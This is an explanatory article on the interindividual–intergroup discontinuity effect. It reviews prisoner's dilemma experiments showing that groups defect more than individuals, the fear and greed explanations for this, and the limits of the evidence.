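# Why groups compete more than individuals: the interindividual–intergroup discontinuity effect

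## The prisoner's dilemma and the comparison between individuals and groups

The interindividual–intergroup discontinuity effect is the tendency of groups dealing with other groups to cooperate less than individuals dealing with individuals. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in laboratory games that students play for small sums of money. Chester Insko, of the University of North Carolina, began the work with John Schopler and other colleagues. In a 1994 grant summary, Insko wrote that two people who meet repeatedly usually cooperate at high rates, while two groups in the same position usually compete, even though competition leaves them worse off than cooperation would. He cited the conflicts in Bosnia and Rwanda as examples of why the problem mattered.

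John Thibaut, a psychologist who took part in the early experiments, named the effect. According to *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025), "discontinuity" refers to the contrast between the hostility common between groups and the friendly dispositions of their members. The experimenters draw group members and lone players from the same pool of students, so groups probably compete more because of something about acting as a group, or facing one, rather than a difference in character.

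### The older idea of group morality

Writers claimed that groups are less moral than their members long before anyone tested the idea. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, trace it back to Plato's *Republic*, where Polemarchus defends the maxim that justice means doing good to friends and evil to enemies. Machiavelli advised rulers to accept disgrace for vices that the safety of the state requires. Hobbes counted force and fraud as virtues in war.

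The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr wrote that a group is more arrogant and hypocritical than an individual and "more ruthless in the pursuit of its ends". He added that responsible statesmen feel the strain in their own conscience, because the accepted habits of politics conflict with ordinary morality. On this account, a statesman who follows one code at home and another in office need not be a bad person.

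Early social psychologists took a less one-sided view of groups. Gustave Le Bon thought crowds were too impulsive to be moral in the sense of showing steady self-restraint, but capable of great self-sacrifice. William McDougall observed that a person's selfish and altruistic impulses usually conflict, but support each other when that person works for a group. Both men relied on the idea of a "group mind", and their views lost favour after Floyd Allport attacked that idea in 1924.

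History alone could not settle who was right, because a war between two states differs from a quarrel between two neighbours in its stakes, its weapons and whether a court has authority over the parties, as well as in the number of people on each side. To isolate the effect of grouping, an experimenter has to hold the other factors constant.

### The game

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Psychologists often call defection the "competitive choice". The two sides choose without knowing what the other has chosen. In the version that Wildschut and Insko used, the payoffs were credits that participants could exchange for a reward:

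| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
| **A defects** | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

If B cooperates, A earns 60 by cooperating and 80 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 20 by cooperating and 40 by defecting. Either way, A earns 20 credits more by defecting, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. But if both defect, they earn 40 each, when they could have earned 60 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, because a side that earns 80 in one round and 20 in the next averages only 50.

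Wildschut and Insko describe the same table through averages. When A switches from cooperating to defecting, A's average payoff over B's two possible choices rises from 40 to 60, while B's average falls from 70 to 30. A defector therefore gains 20 on average and lowers the other side's payoff by 40. Psychologists call this power to change what someone else gets "fate control". Here each side has twice as much power over the other's earnings as over its own.

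A side can defect out of greed or fear. The greed incentive is what it gains by defecting against a cooperator (80 − 60 = 20). The fear incentive is what it gains by defecting against a defector (40 − 20 = 20). The two incentives are equal in this table, and a record of who defected does not show which motive led to the choice. Wildschut and Insko therefore asked participants for their reasons after they had chosen but before they learned the outcome. One item read "I did not trust the other person", and another concerned the wish to earn more than the other person.

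The word "greed" in that last item is ambiguous. A greedy side may want as many credits as it can get, or it may want to finish ahead. Defecting raises a side's own earnings by 20 and lowers its opponent's by 40, so it improves the side's relative position by 60. Someone who cares about winning therefore has a much stronger reason to defect than someone who cares only about their own credits.

*Competition and cooperation between groups and between individuals* (McCallum, Harring and colleagues, 1985) separated the wish to win from the wish to earn more. In the first experiment, two individuals or two pairs of people played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money, and the pairs competed more. The second experiment added a game in which the competitive choice lowered the opponent's payoff without raising the chooser's. Participants cooperated more in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma,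 but groups still competed more than individuals, which is hard to explain if groups simply pursue money more efficiently. McCallum and colleagues attributed a large part of the difference to groups' stronger desire to win, or to avoid losing, regardless of what they earned.

### How severe the conflict is

Not every prisoner's dilemma is equally harsh. In 1967 Anatol Rapoport proposed a single number to describe the difference, the K-index. It divides the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the distance between the best and the worst payoff. For the table above:

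(60 − 40) / (80 − 20) = 20 / 60 ≈ 0.33

The index always lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the conflict is mild, because exploiting a cooperator yields hardly more than cooperating with one, and being exploited is hardly worse than mutual defection. A low value means the conflict is severe, because the two sides have little to gain by cooperating and a lot to gain or lose through exploitation. If the payoff were 52 for mutual cooperation and 48 for mutual defection, with the other payoffs unchanged, the index would fall to about 0.07, and the greed and fear incentives would each rise from 20 to 28. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003), a review of 130 comparisons, found a larger gap between groups and individuals where the conflict was severe.

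A weakness of the index is that it adds greed and fear together. If mutual cooperation pays 75 and mutual defection 55, the index is still one third, but the greed incentive is now 5 and the fear incentive 35, and a distrustful player would see a very different game. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that earlier researchers had observed different rates of cooperation in games with the same index.

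In their own three experiments, in which 1,993 participants made choices as individuals, cooperation rose reliably with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The fear incentive had no significant effect in the two main experiments. The greed incentive reduced cooperation in the main experiment where each participant faced several games with different payoffs, but had no significant effect in the one where each participant played a single game. Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025) pooled the results of many experiments in *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes* and found that no payoff index they examined accounted for more than 7.57% of the variance in cooperation. Part of the remaining variance must come from noise and differences in procedure, but who the players are could also explain a good deal of it.

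### Making the comparison fair

In the basic experiment, one person plays against another in some sessions, and one group of three plays against another in the rest. Each group jointly makes one choice that binds all its members. Both kinds of session use the same payoff matrix.

Groups and individuals should also face the same stakes per person. If three people had to split the 60 credits for mutual cooperation, each would take home 20, and every incentive in the table would shrink to a third of what a lone player faces. Wildschut and Insko avoided this by telling group members that the table showed what each of them would earn. They also kept the words "game" and "player" out of the instructions to avoid suggesting a contest, and gave everyone a short quiz on the payoffs before the choice.

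Insko, Hoyle and colleagues (1988), in *Individual-group discontinuity*, tested what makes three people a group for this purpose by adding one feature of group life at a time. In every condition three people faced three others. In the loosest arrangement, the members of a trio were in separate rooms and shared only their earnings. Other trios sat together in silence, had to discuss their choices before making them separately, or had to reach a consensus on their separate choices. In all these conditions, each member played against one person from the opposing trio. In the last condition, the trio played as a single unit against the other trio.

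Trios that had to reach consensus cooperated as little as trios that played as a single unit, and both cooperated less than the other trios. Requiring consensus produced the low level of cooperation typical of groups, whereas sharing money, sitting together and even discussing the decision did not. Insko and colleagues concluded that people need a consensus rule before they become a group in the psychological sense.

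Later experimenters often used groups whose members interacted less than these did. Wildschut and Insko told participants that they belonged to a group of around ten whose majority vote would decide, but members never met or spoke, and nobody counted the votes. Each of the 398 students made one choice in one round, so the researchers could treat each choice as an independent observation instead of having one set of interdependent choices per session. The supposed group members still defected more often than the individuals. However, this design measures how someone votes on behalf of a group, which may differ from what the group would decide after arguing about it.

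In their 2015 accountability experiment, Wildschut and colleagues removed the joint decision. Six women sat in cubicles, three on each side of a laboratory. Each had a minute to think, a minute to talk by video with the woman in the opposite cubicle, and a minute to decide alone. In the group sessions, the experimenters described the three women on one side as a group that would divide its earnings equally. In the other sessions, they described them as separate people doing the same experiment. Because each woman spoke with one other woman for the same amount of time in both kinds of session, any difference between them must come from group membership and the shared earnings.

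Another difficulty is that moving from one against one to three against three changes the size of both the participant's own side and the opponent. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes a way to separate the two changes by adding sessions in which one person faces a trio and sessions in which a trio faces one person. Fear should grow with the size of the opponent, and greed with the size of one's own side. In earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments of this kind, trios facing trios defected most, individuals facing individuals defected least, and the mixed pairings fell in between. This pattern is consistent with a role for both motives if a larger opponent works through fear and a larger own side through greed, but defection rates alone cannot confirm that assumption.

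### Three kinds of explanation

A player who cared only about their own credits would defect in any single round of the game. Many individuals cooperate instead, even when they are anonymous and will never meet the other player again. Groups that defect more are therefore closer than individuals to the choice game theory predicts for a self-interested player. Much of the dispute over the effect is about whether this is a moral failing or clear thinking.

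Insko and his colleagues have mostly favoured fear and greed as explanations. Members of a group expect worse treatment from another group than a person expects from another person, so they defect to protect themselves. They are also keener than individuals to profit from a cooperative opponent, or to beat one. If this is right, the gap between groups and individuals should narrow when groups have good reason to trust each other or cannot profit from exploiting each other.

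Greed may also come from relations within the group. Fellow members may provide cover for a selfish choice by supporting it, sharing the blame, or supplying the excuse that it was for their sake. They may also press for it because they expect loyalty and regard generosity to outsiders as a kind of betrayal. Wildschut and Insko list cover and pressure as separate explanations, and the two have opposite implications for accountability. When members know that the others will learn how each of them chose, they should defect less if they were relying on the group for cover, but more if they fear the others' disapproval.

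Groups may also understand the payoffs better. Three people who talk through the table are more likely than one to notice that defecting pays 20 credits more in either column, while a lone player may cooperate out of habit or without noticing this. If so, the gap should shrink once individuals understand the game as well as groups do. Groups might even cooperate more than individuals when the same two sides play many rounds and defection can provoke retaliation, because a side that thinks ahead will see that 60 credits a round from mutual cooperation is better than 40 from mutual defection.

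## What the laboratory comparisons found

### The standard experiment

In 1990 Insko, Schopler and three colleagues published an experiment whose procedure other researchers have since treated as the standard test of the discontinuity effect. Takemura and Yuki repeated it with students in Japan and describe it in detail in *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?*

Participants receive numbers in place of names, and the experimenter takes them one by one to two rooms that open onto a shared space. Each room holds one person in an individual session and three in a group session. Everyone listens to the rules, takes a short quiz and plays a practice round with the experimenter. They then play ten rounds for money. Participants have heard that there will be more than ten, so they cannot save a defection for the last round, when the other side would have no chance to retaliate.

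Each round takes about a minute. Participants turn over a sheet with the payoffs and think about it for 20 seconds, during which group members may talk among themselves. In individual sessions, the two players then meet at a table outside the rooms. In group sessions, each group sends a representative, who can change from round to round. The pair have 15 seconds to talk and know that nothing they say is binding. Back in their rooms, participants have 20 seconds to write down a choice, and groups must reach a consensus. The experimenter collects the choices, tells both sides what they earned and hands out a new sheet.

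In the Japanese version, the four payoffs were in the ratio 1:2:3:4, like the 20, 40, 60 and 80 credits in the previous section's table. On the sheet with the highest payoffs, mutual cooperation earned each participant 123 yen, then about a dollar, and exploiting a cooperator earned 164 yen. The amounts per person were the same for group members and individuals.

In the 1990 experiment, individuals defected in 5% of rounds and groups in 51%. In the table of credits, each defection lowers the two sides' combined earnings by 20, so a side earns an average of 59 credits a round when both sides defect 5% of the time and about 50 when both defect 51% of the time.

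Takemura and Yuki set these rates beside eleven other comparisons from six more papers by Insko and his collaborators. Individuals defected in 4% to 29% of rounds (about 15% on average), and groups in 28% to 75% (about 51% on average). Groups defected more in all twelve comparisons, by 19 to 47 percentage points. Since groups cooperated about half the time, Insko's statement that two groups in this position usually compete is a little too strong.

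### When the gap is larger

In their 2003 review, Wildschut and colleagues analyzed 130 comparisons from 48 experiments to look for conditions that could explain why the gap varies so much. They identified four conditions, each associated with a larger gap even after they accounted for the other three.

One of these concerns the opponent. In some experiments both sides chose freely, while in others the experimenter controlled one side's choices and made them either cooperative or reciprocal, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The gap was smaller against reciprocal opponents than against free or cooperative ones. Suppose an opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous choice. With the payoffs in the table, a side that always defects earns 80 credits in the first round and 40 in each later round, an average of 44 over ten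 rounds. It could have earned 60 per round by cooperating throughout. Against an opponent that always cooperates, constant defection earns 80 every round. Lodewijkx, Rabbie and Visser (2006), in *Better to be safe than to be sorry*, went further than the review and argued that cautious reciprocation can eliminate the gap.

The gap was also larger when group members made one decision together than when each decided separately. This is consistent with Insko and colleagues' 1988 experiment, in which trios became as competitive as groups only once they had to reach a consensus.

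Free conversation between the two sides also widened the gap, but a wider gap does not have to mean more conflict. In the 1990 experiment, where the sides talked before every choice, individuals defected 5% of the time and groups 51%. Wildschut and Insko allowed no talk in their 2025 experiment, and in the version with the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, 43% of individuals and 69% of supposed group members defected. The gap was 46 points with talk and 26 without, yet both individuals and groups defected less with talk. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as the number of rounds, so talk may not be the cause. But the figures show how the gap can grow when individuals become much more cooperative and groups only somewhat more.

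Finally, the gap was larger where the conflict of interest was severe. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001) tested this in *When groups are more competitive than individuals* by varying how far one side's gain was the other side's loss. As the conflict grew more severe, groups defected more often and individuals did not. The increase was larger for groups of women than for groups of men. Individuals probably do respond to the payoffs, however. They did in the much larger experiments by Gächter and colleagues, and a smaller experiment could easily miss such a response.

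The review compares experiments that also differed in participants, stakes and instructions, so its associations are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only one condition. The 1988 and 2001 experiments provide this stronger evidence about the effects of the joint decision and the severity of the conflict.

The review's results also suggest that the conditions of the 1990 experiment unusually favoured the effect. Opponents chose freely, groups made joint decisions, and a conversation preceded every choice. The experiment's 46-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how much more competitive groups are in general.

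### Other payoffs and other games

By 1991 Insko's team had found the effect in six studies, but nearly all had the same format. *The Generality of the Individual-Group Discontinuity Effect* (Schopler, Insko and colleagues, 1991) therefore reported three more, which varied whether the payoffs were positive or negative, how large they were, and whether the two sides had equal power. Groups defected significantly more than individuals in all three.

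In the unequal game, defecting raised the stronger side's payoff from 33 to 42 and cut the weaker side's average payoff from 52.5 to 22.5. The weaker side could not affect the stronger side's earnings, so the stronger side had nothing to fear. Even so, the gap between groups and individuals did not differ significantly from the gap in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If the gap does persist in the unequal game, fear cannot be its only cause. Schopler and his colleagues analysed only the stronger side's choices, so the study does not show how weak groups behave.

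Wildschut and Insko filled that gap in their 2025 experiment, in which some participants had twice as much power as their opponents over either their own earnings or the other side's. Across all conditions, 74% of group members and 63% of individuals defected. They concluded that the discontinuity effect does not depend on the balance of power, because its size did not differ significantly between the equal and unequal games. That conclusion is open to doubt, because the effect was 26 points when power was equal and averaged only about 7 points when it was unequal, mainly because individuals defected much more often in the unequal games. They acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

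Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1994), in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, compared play among three individuals with play among three groups in an extended version of the game. Groups competed more than individuals, and the difference was as large as with two sides. In a second experiment, they used two games designed to model contests between groups, and groups again competed more.

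The effect also appears without a payoff table. In the 2001 paper, Schopler and colleagues had participants make origami products under exchange rules that reproduced the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma. The gap between groups and individuals was about as large as with an ordinary payoff table. This makes it less likely that the effect arises only because groups are quicker to treat a table of numbers as a puzzle or a contest. Wildschut and Insko also cite bargaining experiments in which one side proposes how to divide a sum of money. Groups dealing with groups claimed a larger share than individuals dealing with individuals.

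However, groups are not more aggressive in every conflict. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* gave each participant 500 yen and a button. The side that pressed first paid 100 yen per person and cost each person on the other side 400 yen. If nobody pressed, everyone kept their 500 yen, so a side that cared about its earnings had no reason to attack unless it expected an attack. Trios facing trios attacked about as often as individuals facing individuals, roughly 40% of the time. Trios attacked about twice as often when they faced a single person. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggest it may have happened because a trio stood to lose 1,200 yen in total while its opponent stood to lose only 400.

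Wolf and colleagues compared the prisoner's dilemma with three other games, including chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Groups competed more than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other three. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, while in the other three games and the button game, the best choice depends on what a side expects its opponent to do. The effect may therefore appear reliably only in conflicts where, as in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the better choice for each side.

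### Japanese participants and larger groups

Nearly all the early participants were American. Psychologists have often described Americans as individualists and Japanese people as collectivists, who supposedly favour their own group, distrust outsiders and value harmony between individuals. If that description were right, the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals should be larger in Japan.

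Takemura and Yuki compared individuals and groups using 160 students at Hokkaido University, 134 of them men. Individuals defected in 26% of rounds and groups in 50%, and groups defected more in all ten rounds. The difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. But the gap of 24 percentage points was smaller than in most of the American experiments, because Japanese individuals defected more often than American individuals usually did, while Japanese groups defected about as often as American groups.

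The researchers suggest that the individuals acted out of distrust. According to the psychologists Toshio and Midori Yamagishi, people in Japan rely on close, lasting relationships and have less need to trust strangers. The players in this experiment were strangers. Takemura and Yuki could not test whether the two countries really differ because most of the American papers did not report the standard deviations needed for such a test. An earlier study had found no difference between American and Dutch participants.

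The word "discontinuity" implies a jump in competition between one person and a group, rather than a steady rise as a group grows. McGlynn and Harding (2009), in *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, tested this with 487 students. Individuals played ten rounds against another individual or against a group of two to eight people. Two individuals cooperated more than an individual and a group did, but group size made no difference, with pairs behaving like larger groups. Before play began, individuals and groups already distrusted each other.

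This supports the idea of a jump, with some reservations. If McGlynn and Harding ran the same number of sessions for each group size, they ran about eleven of each, too few to rule out a modest trend. Every group also faced a single person, so the experiment does not show whether two groups of eight would treat each other differently from two groups of two. And even a group of eight is small enough for everyone to take part in one conversation.

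### What turns people into a group

If two people are enough, something other than their number must make them act as a group. Psychologists use the term "entitativity" for the degree to which a set of people seems to be a single unit. Max Wertheimer in 1923 and Donald Campbell in 1958 proposed that people give this impression when they share a common fate, are close together, or resemble each other.

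In *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Insko, Wildschut and Cohen (2013) varied common fate, proximity and similarity. In their first experiment, two sets of three people competed more when the members of each set shared a common fate. In the second, they varied these cues for one set only and placed the members of the other set in separate rooms. When the first set shared a common fate, both sets competed more. People therefore seem to respond both to whether their opponents form a unit and to whether they belong to one themselves. Proximity and similarity had no consistent effect.

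Experimenters can also use voting rules to separate the effect of acting as a group from the effect of facing one. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group*, three people always faced a supposed set of three others. The experimenters varied whether a majority vote bound the participants' own set, the other set, both or neither. This kept the number of people constant, unlike a comparison between one person and a trio.

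Böhm (2010) came to a different view of shared fate in a dissertation at the University of Jena, *When does the sheep become a wolf?* Böhm argued that in earlier experiments, group members had usually both shared their earnings and come to think of themselves as "us" facing "them". Böhm varied these factors separately in two experiments, one using an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it, and the other using the prisoner's dilemma. Making people think of themselves as group members was enough to reduce cooperation, whereas sharing earnings was not. Another of his experiments suggested that discussion within a group can create this sense of identity, which might be one reason groups that talk before deciding are so competitive.

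Böhm, Rothermund and Kirchkamp studied the same question in two experiments, reported in *Social categorization and group-motivated interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (2013). They divided participants into "minimal groups," which have no history or purpose. This alone increased defection in the prisoner's dilemma, whether each participant's earnings were separate or shared within a trio. The second experiment used a game where each side's choice affects only the other side's earnings. The researchers attributed the greater competition to a wish to do better than the other group, as McCallum and colleagues had in 1985 with a similar game.

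These findings are compatible with those of Insko, Wildschut and Cohen if shared fate matters because it makes people see themselves and others as groups. Their analysis gives some support to this, since it linked shared fate to competition through perceived entitativity. But labels do not always have much effect. In the 2015 accountability experiment by Wildschut and colleagues, women in groups who expected their choices to remain private defected only slightly more often than individuals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experimenters who want a large gap have mostly had group members decide jointly.

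### How reliable the evidence is

Most of the experiments were small, and smaller than their number of participants suggests. A group session of the standard experiment uses six people but yields only one independent observation, because the two groups influence each other throughout. The 160 students in Japan therefore provided 44 observations, only 18 of them from group sessions. With so few observations, chance alone can move the estimated gap by many points, and it may account for much of the variation between the American experiments.

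Wildschut and Insko had 398 participants, each counted as an independent observation, and only one of the 48 experiments in the 2003 review had a larger sample. Even so, their overall gap of 11 points was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

None of the early researchers preregistered their experiments by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Preregistration became common in social psychology only later, and Wildschut and Insko say they too had finished their experiment before it did. Without such a record, readers cannot tell which analyses a researcher chose after seeing the results, so the reported differences between men and women deserve particular caution. These differences appear in some experiments but not in others, and in the 1991 study of power, gender mattered only in an unexpected combination with the type of payoff table and the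 order of the items.

Much of the evidence also comes from people who worked together. Insko co-wrote all seven American papers that Takemura and Yuki used for comparison, and Schopler co-wrote most of them. Four of the 2003 review's five authors also ran experiments on the effect, and they chose the four conditions they tested because their own theory of fear and greed predicted them. In 2025 Wildschut and Insko still relied on that review as the field's meta-analysis. Insko also advised on planning the Japanese experiment and interpreting its results. None of this is improper, but a research team can pass on procedural habits that produce an effect without anyone noticing.

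Replications by other teams are therefore valuable. In the United States, Winquist and Larson asked in *Source of the discontinuity effect* (2004) whether people compete because they are in a group or because they are playing against one. They found evidence for both, but more for being in a group. McGlynn and Harding found more competition whenever one side was a group, and Böhm and his colleagues found it in Germany with a different way of forming groups. These researchers were testing their own ideas rather than trying to reproduce the figures from 1990. Their results make it unlikely that the effect is a product of one laboratory, but they provide little evidence on whether a gap as large as 46 points would appear again.

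The participants were nearly all students, and the samples were often unbalanced by sex, with mostly men in Japan and mostly or only women in the two Southampton experiments. Participants usually played strangers for small sums in a single match of at most ten rounds. A group that had played many opponents, or whose members had worked together for years, might behave differently.

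## The view that groups distrust more and want more

Insko, Schopler and Wildschut attribute the discontinuity effect to fear and greed. In their view, people distrust groups more than they distrust individuals, and groups care more than individuals do about gaining from the other side and about beating it.

Each motive can explain cases that the other does not. Fear can explain why a lone player would treat a group worse than another individual. Greed can explain why groups defected more than individuals in the 1991 game where the other side could not hurt them. Together they can explain why Wildschut and colleagues found a smaller gap between groups and individuals when opponents reciprocate, since such an opponent does not threaten a cooperative side and is not worth exploiting for long.

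The role of fear in a prisoner's dilemma is less obvious. Defecting always earns 20 credits more than cooperating, so a player who cared only about credits would defect even against an opponent they trusted completely. Distrust can change a player's choice only if they would give up 20 credits to cooperate with someone who cooperates, but not with someone who defects. The fear explanation therefore depends on many people being willing to cooperate if their opponent does, and defecting against groups because they do not expect groups to cooperate.

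### Distrust as a learned expectation

On this view, people already distrust groups before they take part in an experiment. In *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017) describe this distrust as a set of learned beliefs that members of other groups are more aggressive, deceitful and competitive than individuals. Someone who holds these beliefs can be wary of a particular group without having had a bad experience with it.

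Takemura and Yuki cite two studies by Insko's team that support this account. In 1989 Hoyle, Pinkley and Insko found that people generally believe relations between groups are more competitive than those between individuals. In 1996 Pemberton, Insko and Schopler found that in daily life people also experience competitive dealings more often between groups than between individuals.

If both findings are right, the distrust is partly accurate, because groups in the 1990 experiment defected far more often than individuals. Distrust can also sustain itself, since a group that defects as a precaution gives its opponent a reason to do the same. After the first round, an experimenter can't easily tell whether distrust caused the defection or resulted from it.

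Insko and his colleagues also speculated that natural selection among groups favoured wariness, since groups that were always hostile or always peaceful would have failed in the long run. The laboratory comparisons cannot show whether this is right, because students would arrive with the same distrust whether they had learned or inherited it.

### A game with a way out

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a frightened player and a greedy player make the same choice. Insko's team separated them by adding a third option, a safe withdrawal. Suppose that withdrawing earns a side 50 credits whatever the other side does, and that the other payoffs stay as they were:

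| A's choice | A earns if B cooperates | A earns if B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 60 | 20 |
| **Defect** | 80 | 40 |
| **Withdraw** | 50 | 50 |

A player who expects B to defect now does best by withdrawing, which earns 10 credits more than defecting. Defecting beats withdrawing only if B cooperates, so a player who still defects is probably hoping to exploit B.

Let q be the probability that B cooperates, and assume that B otherwise defects. Defecting earns more on average than withdrawing when 80q + 40(1 − q) > 50, that is, when q > 0.25. Cooperating earns more on average than withdrawing when 60q + 20(1 − q) > 50, that is, when q > 0.75. Greater trust therefore makes cooperating safer but also exploiting B more rewarding.

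Insko, Kirchner and colleagues (2005) called this the paradox of expected cooperation in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*. They studied it in two experiments with a game in which players could cooperate, defect or withdraw. In the first experiment, they varied how trustworthy the opponent appeared. Both groups and individuals cooperated more with a trustworthy opponent, but trust had no significant effect on how often they defected, so most of the extra cooperation presumably came from participants who would otherwise have withdrawn.

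This fits the idea that fear leads to withdrawal and greed to defection. It also suggests that reassurance helps people cooperate when they want to but feel unsafe, and does little to restrain those who want to exploit the other side. But greedy participants should have defected more once they trusted their opponent, and they did not. Insko and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought it unfair to compete with someone trustworthy.

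In the second experiment, some participants faced opponents from their own social category. Sharing a category again increased cooperation among both groups and individuals. This time it also increased defection, but only among groups. Some groups apparently saw a chance to exploit the goodwill they expected from the other side, as the paradox predicts. The difference between same-category groups and individuals was larger among guilt-prone participants. This makes more sense if members feel they owe something to their own side than if greed is ordinary selfishness.

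### Being a group and facing a group

Wildschut, Insko and Pinter used a different method in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007), the experiment in which three people always faced three supposed opponents and only the voting rules changed. If fear comes from facing a group and greed from belonging to one, then facing a group and belonging to one should each increase defection, and both together should increase it further.

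Participants defected least when a majority vote bound neither set, more when a vote bound one set, and most when votes bound both. When a vote bound only one set, it made no significant difference whether that set was their own or the other one. Acting as a group and facing a group therefore each seem to contribute to the effect, by broadly similar amounts.

Fear and greed may still contribute by different amounts. Winquist and Larson also compared the effect of being in a group with the effect of playing against one, and found that distrust helped to explain both. Being in a group apparently made people more suspicious of their opponent, perhaps because members voice their worries to each other. If so, fear causes part of the increase in defection that comes from being in a group, and an experiment that varies only which players are groups cannot show how large that part is.

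Removing the danger makes greed easier to isolate. The 1991 game removed it for the stronger side, as did a 1983 experiment by Insko and colleagues, described by Wildschut and Insko. Three groups of four folded different origami products, which they could exchange for money at the end. One group's products were more valuable and easier to make, and it could confiscate the others' products without trading for them. This group earned the most and treated the others with "remarkable callousness". The experiment shows that a group may exploit others when it has little to fear from them, but not that it would do so more than an individual in the same position.

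### Reactions to mistakes

Reinders Folmer and colleagues separated the motives by introducing random errors. They had 294 students in Amsterdam play 35 rounds, either for themselves or as the representative of a university team. In each round, the participant received ten coins and decided how many to give to the other player. A coin was worth 50 cents to the player who kept it and 100 cents to the player who received it. The other player was a computer program that gave six coins in the first round and then matched the number the participant had given in the previous round.

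For half the participants, the computer removed three coins from a gift every fourth round, alternating between gifts from the participant and gifts from the opponent. Participants knew when the computer had shrunk a gift they gave, but not when it had shrunk one they received. Someone who fears the other side should suspect that a small gift was deliberate and give less in return. Someone who is greedy should be reluctant to compensate the opponent when the computer shrinks their own gift.

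Without errors, representatives and individuals gave almost the same after the first round, averaging 6.15 and 6.13 coins. With errors, representatives averaged 4.96 coins and individuals 5.81. Representatives averaged 4.29 coins and individuals 5.39 in the rounds just after the opponent's gift had shrunk, compared with 4.98 and 5.82 just after their own gift had shrunk. Errors significantly widened the gap between representatives and individuals only in the rounds after the opponent's gift had shrunk. Reinders Folmer and colleagues therefore concluded that representatives coped worse with errors because they were more afraid, and found no support for greed as an explanation.

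Compared with the same rounds in the version without errors, the gap grew by about 1.2 coins after the opponent's errors and by about 0.8 after the participant's own. That difference is too small to rule out a role for greed.

The participants' impressions of their opponent are more direct evidence of distrust. In the version without errors, representatives and individuals gave equally and so received equal treatment from the program, but representatives rated their opponent's intentions slightly lower (4.06 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale). The difference was similar in the version with errors, though it was only just significant when the researchers combined the two versions (p = 0.048). Representatives also believed more strongly than individuals that their opponent cared about earning as much as possible and about finishing ahead.

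### A game where only fear gives a reason to attack

If groups inspire fear, they should also do so in the button game of *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, where an attack costs the attacker 100 yen and is worthwhile only if the attacker expects to be attacked. The researchers chose the game because of an earlier experiment by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, in which only one of 26 participants attacked when the opponent had no button, but nearly half did when both players had one. Few people, then, were willing to pay just to leave the other player worse off.

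The payoffs also determine how much a side must fear an attack before attacking is its better option. Let p be the probability that the opponent will try to attack, and suppose that each side has an even chance of being faster when both try. A side that holds back can expect 500 − 400p yen per person, and a side that attacks can expect 400 − 150p. Attacking is better when p is above 0.4. Participants who thought groups more aggressive than individuals should therefore have put p above 0.4 more often when they faced a trio.

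Individuals attacked a trio about as often as they attacked another individual. Only trios facing a single person attacked more often, even though the threat to them came from the smaller side. The researchers suggest that these trios may have attacked more because they risked a larger total loss, and because they wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic and strike first. If they did expect this, fear would still have caused the attacks, but it would have been fear of a frightened individual, which the theory does not predict.

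The experiment does not rule out a moderate effect, because with 50 observations per pairing and attack rates near 40%, the margin of error on a difference between two pairings is about 19 percentage points. The button game also may not measure the kind of distrust that matters in the prisoner's dilemma. People who believe that groups are greedy should expect a group to exploit them when it can profit from doing so. But an attacker in the button game takes nothing from its victim, so believing that groups are greedy gives people no reason to expect an attack.

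### The 2025 power experiment

In their experiment, Wildschut and Insko recorded the expectations, choices and motives of the same 398 students. Before making their single choice, the students described the other side on nine scales, such as "honest" to "dishonest". The researchers averaged these into a score from 1 to 7, where a higher score means a worse expectation and 4 means "unsure". After choosing, the students rated the reasons for their choice, also from 1 to 7.

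Overall, 74% of group members and 63% of individuals defected. The table gives the results for each position, with individuals first and group members second:

| Position | Defected | Negative expectations | Distrust as a reason | Concern with winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 43% / 69% | 3.38 / 3.27 | 3.32 / 3.64 | 3.45 / 4.41 |
| Less power over the other's earnings | 65% / 68% | 3.44 / 3.57 | 3.54 / 3.82 | 3.88 / 4.46 |
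| More power over the other's earnings | 84% / 87% | 3.41 / 3.71 | 3.53 / 4.22 | 4.12 / 4.92 |
| Less power over own earnings | 54% / 74% | 3.12 / 3.65 | 3.22 / 3.89 | 3.47 / 4.80 |
| More power over own earnings | 74% / 75% | 3.20 / 3.54 | 3.64 / 3.78 | 4.00 / 5.00 |

Participants with more power than their opponent defected 80% of the time, compared with 65% for those with less power. The kind of power made no significant difference. The more powerful participants cared more about winning but did not differ significantly in distrust, so Wildschut and Insko attribute their behaviour to greed.

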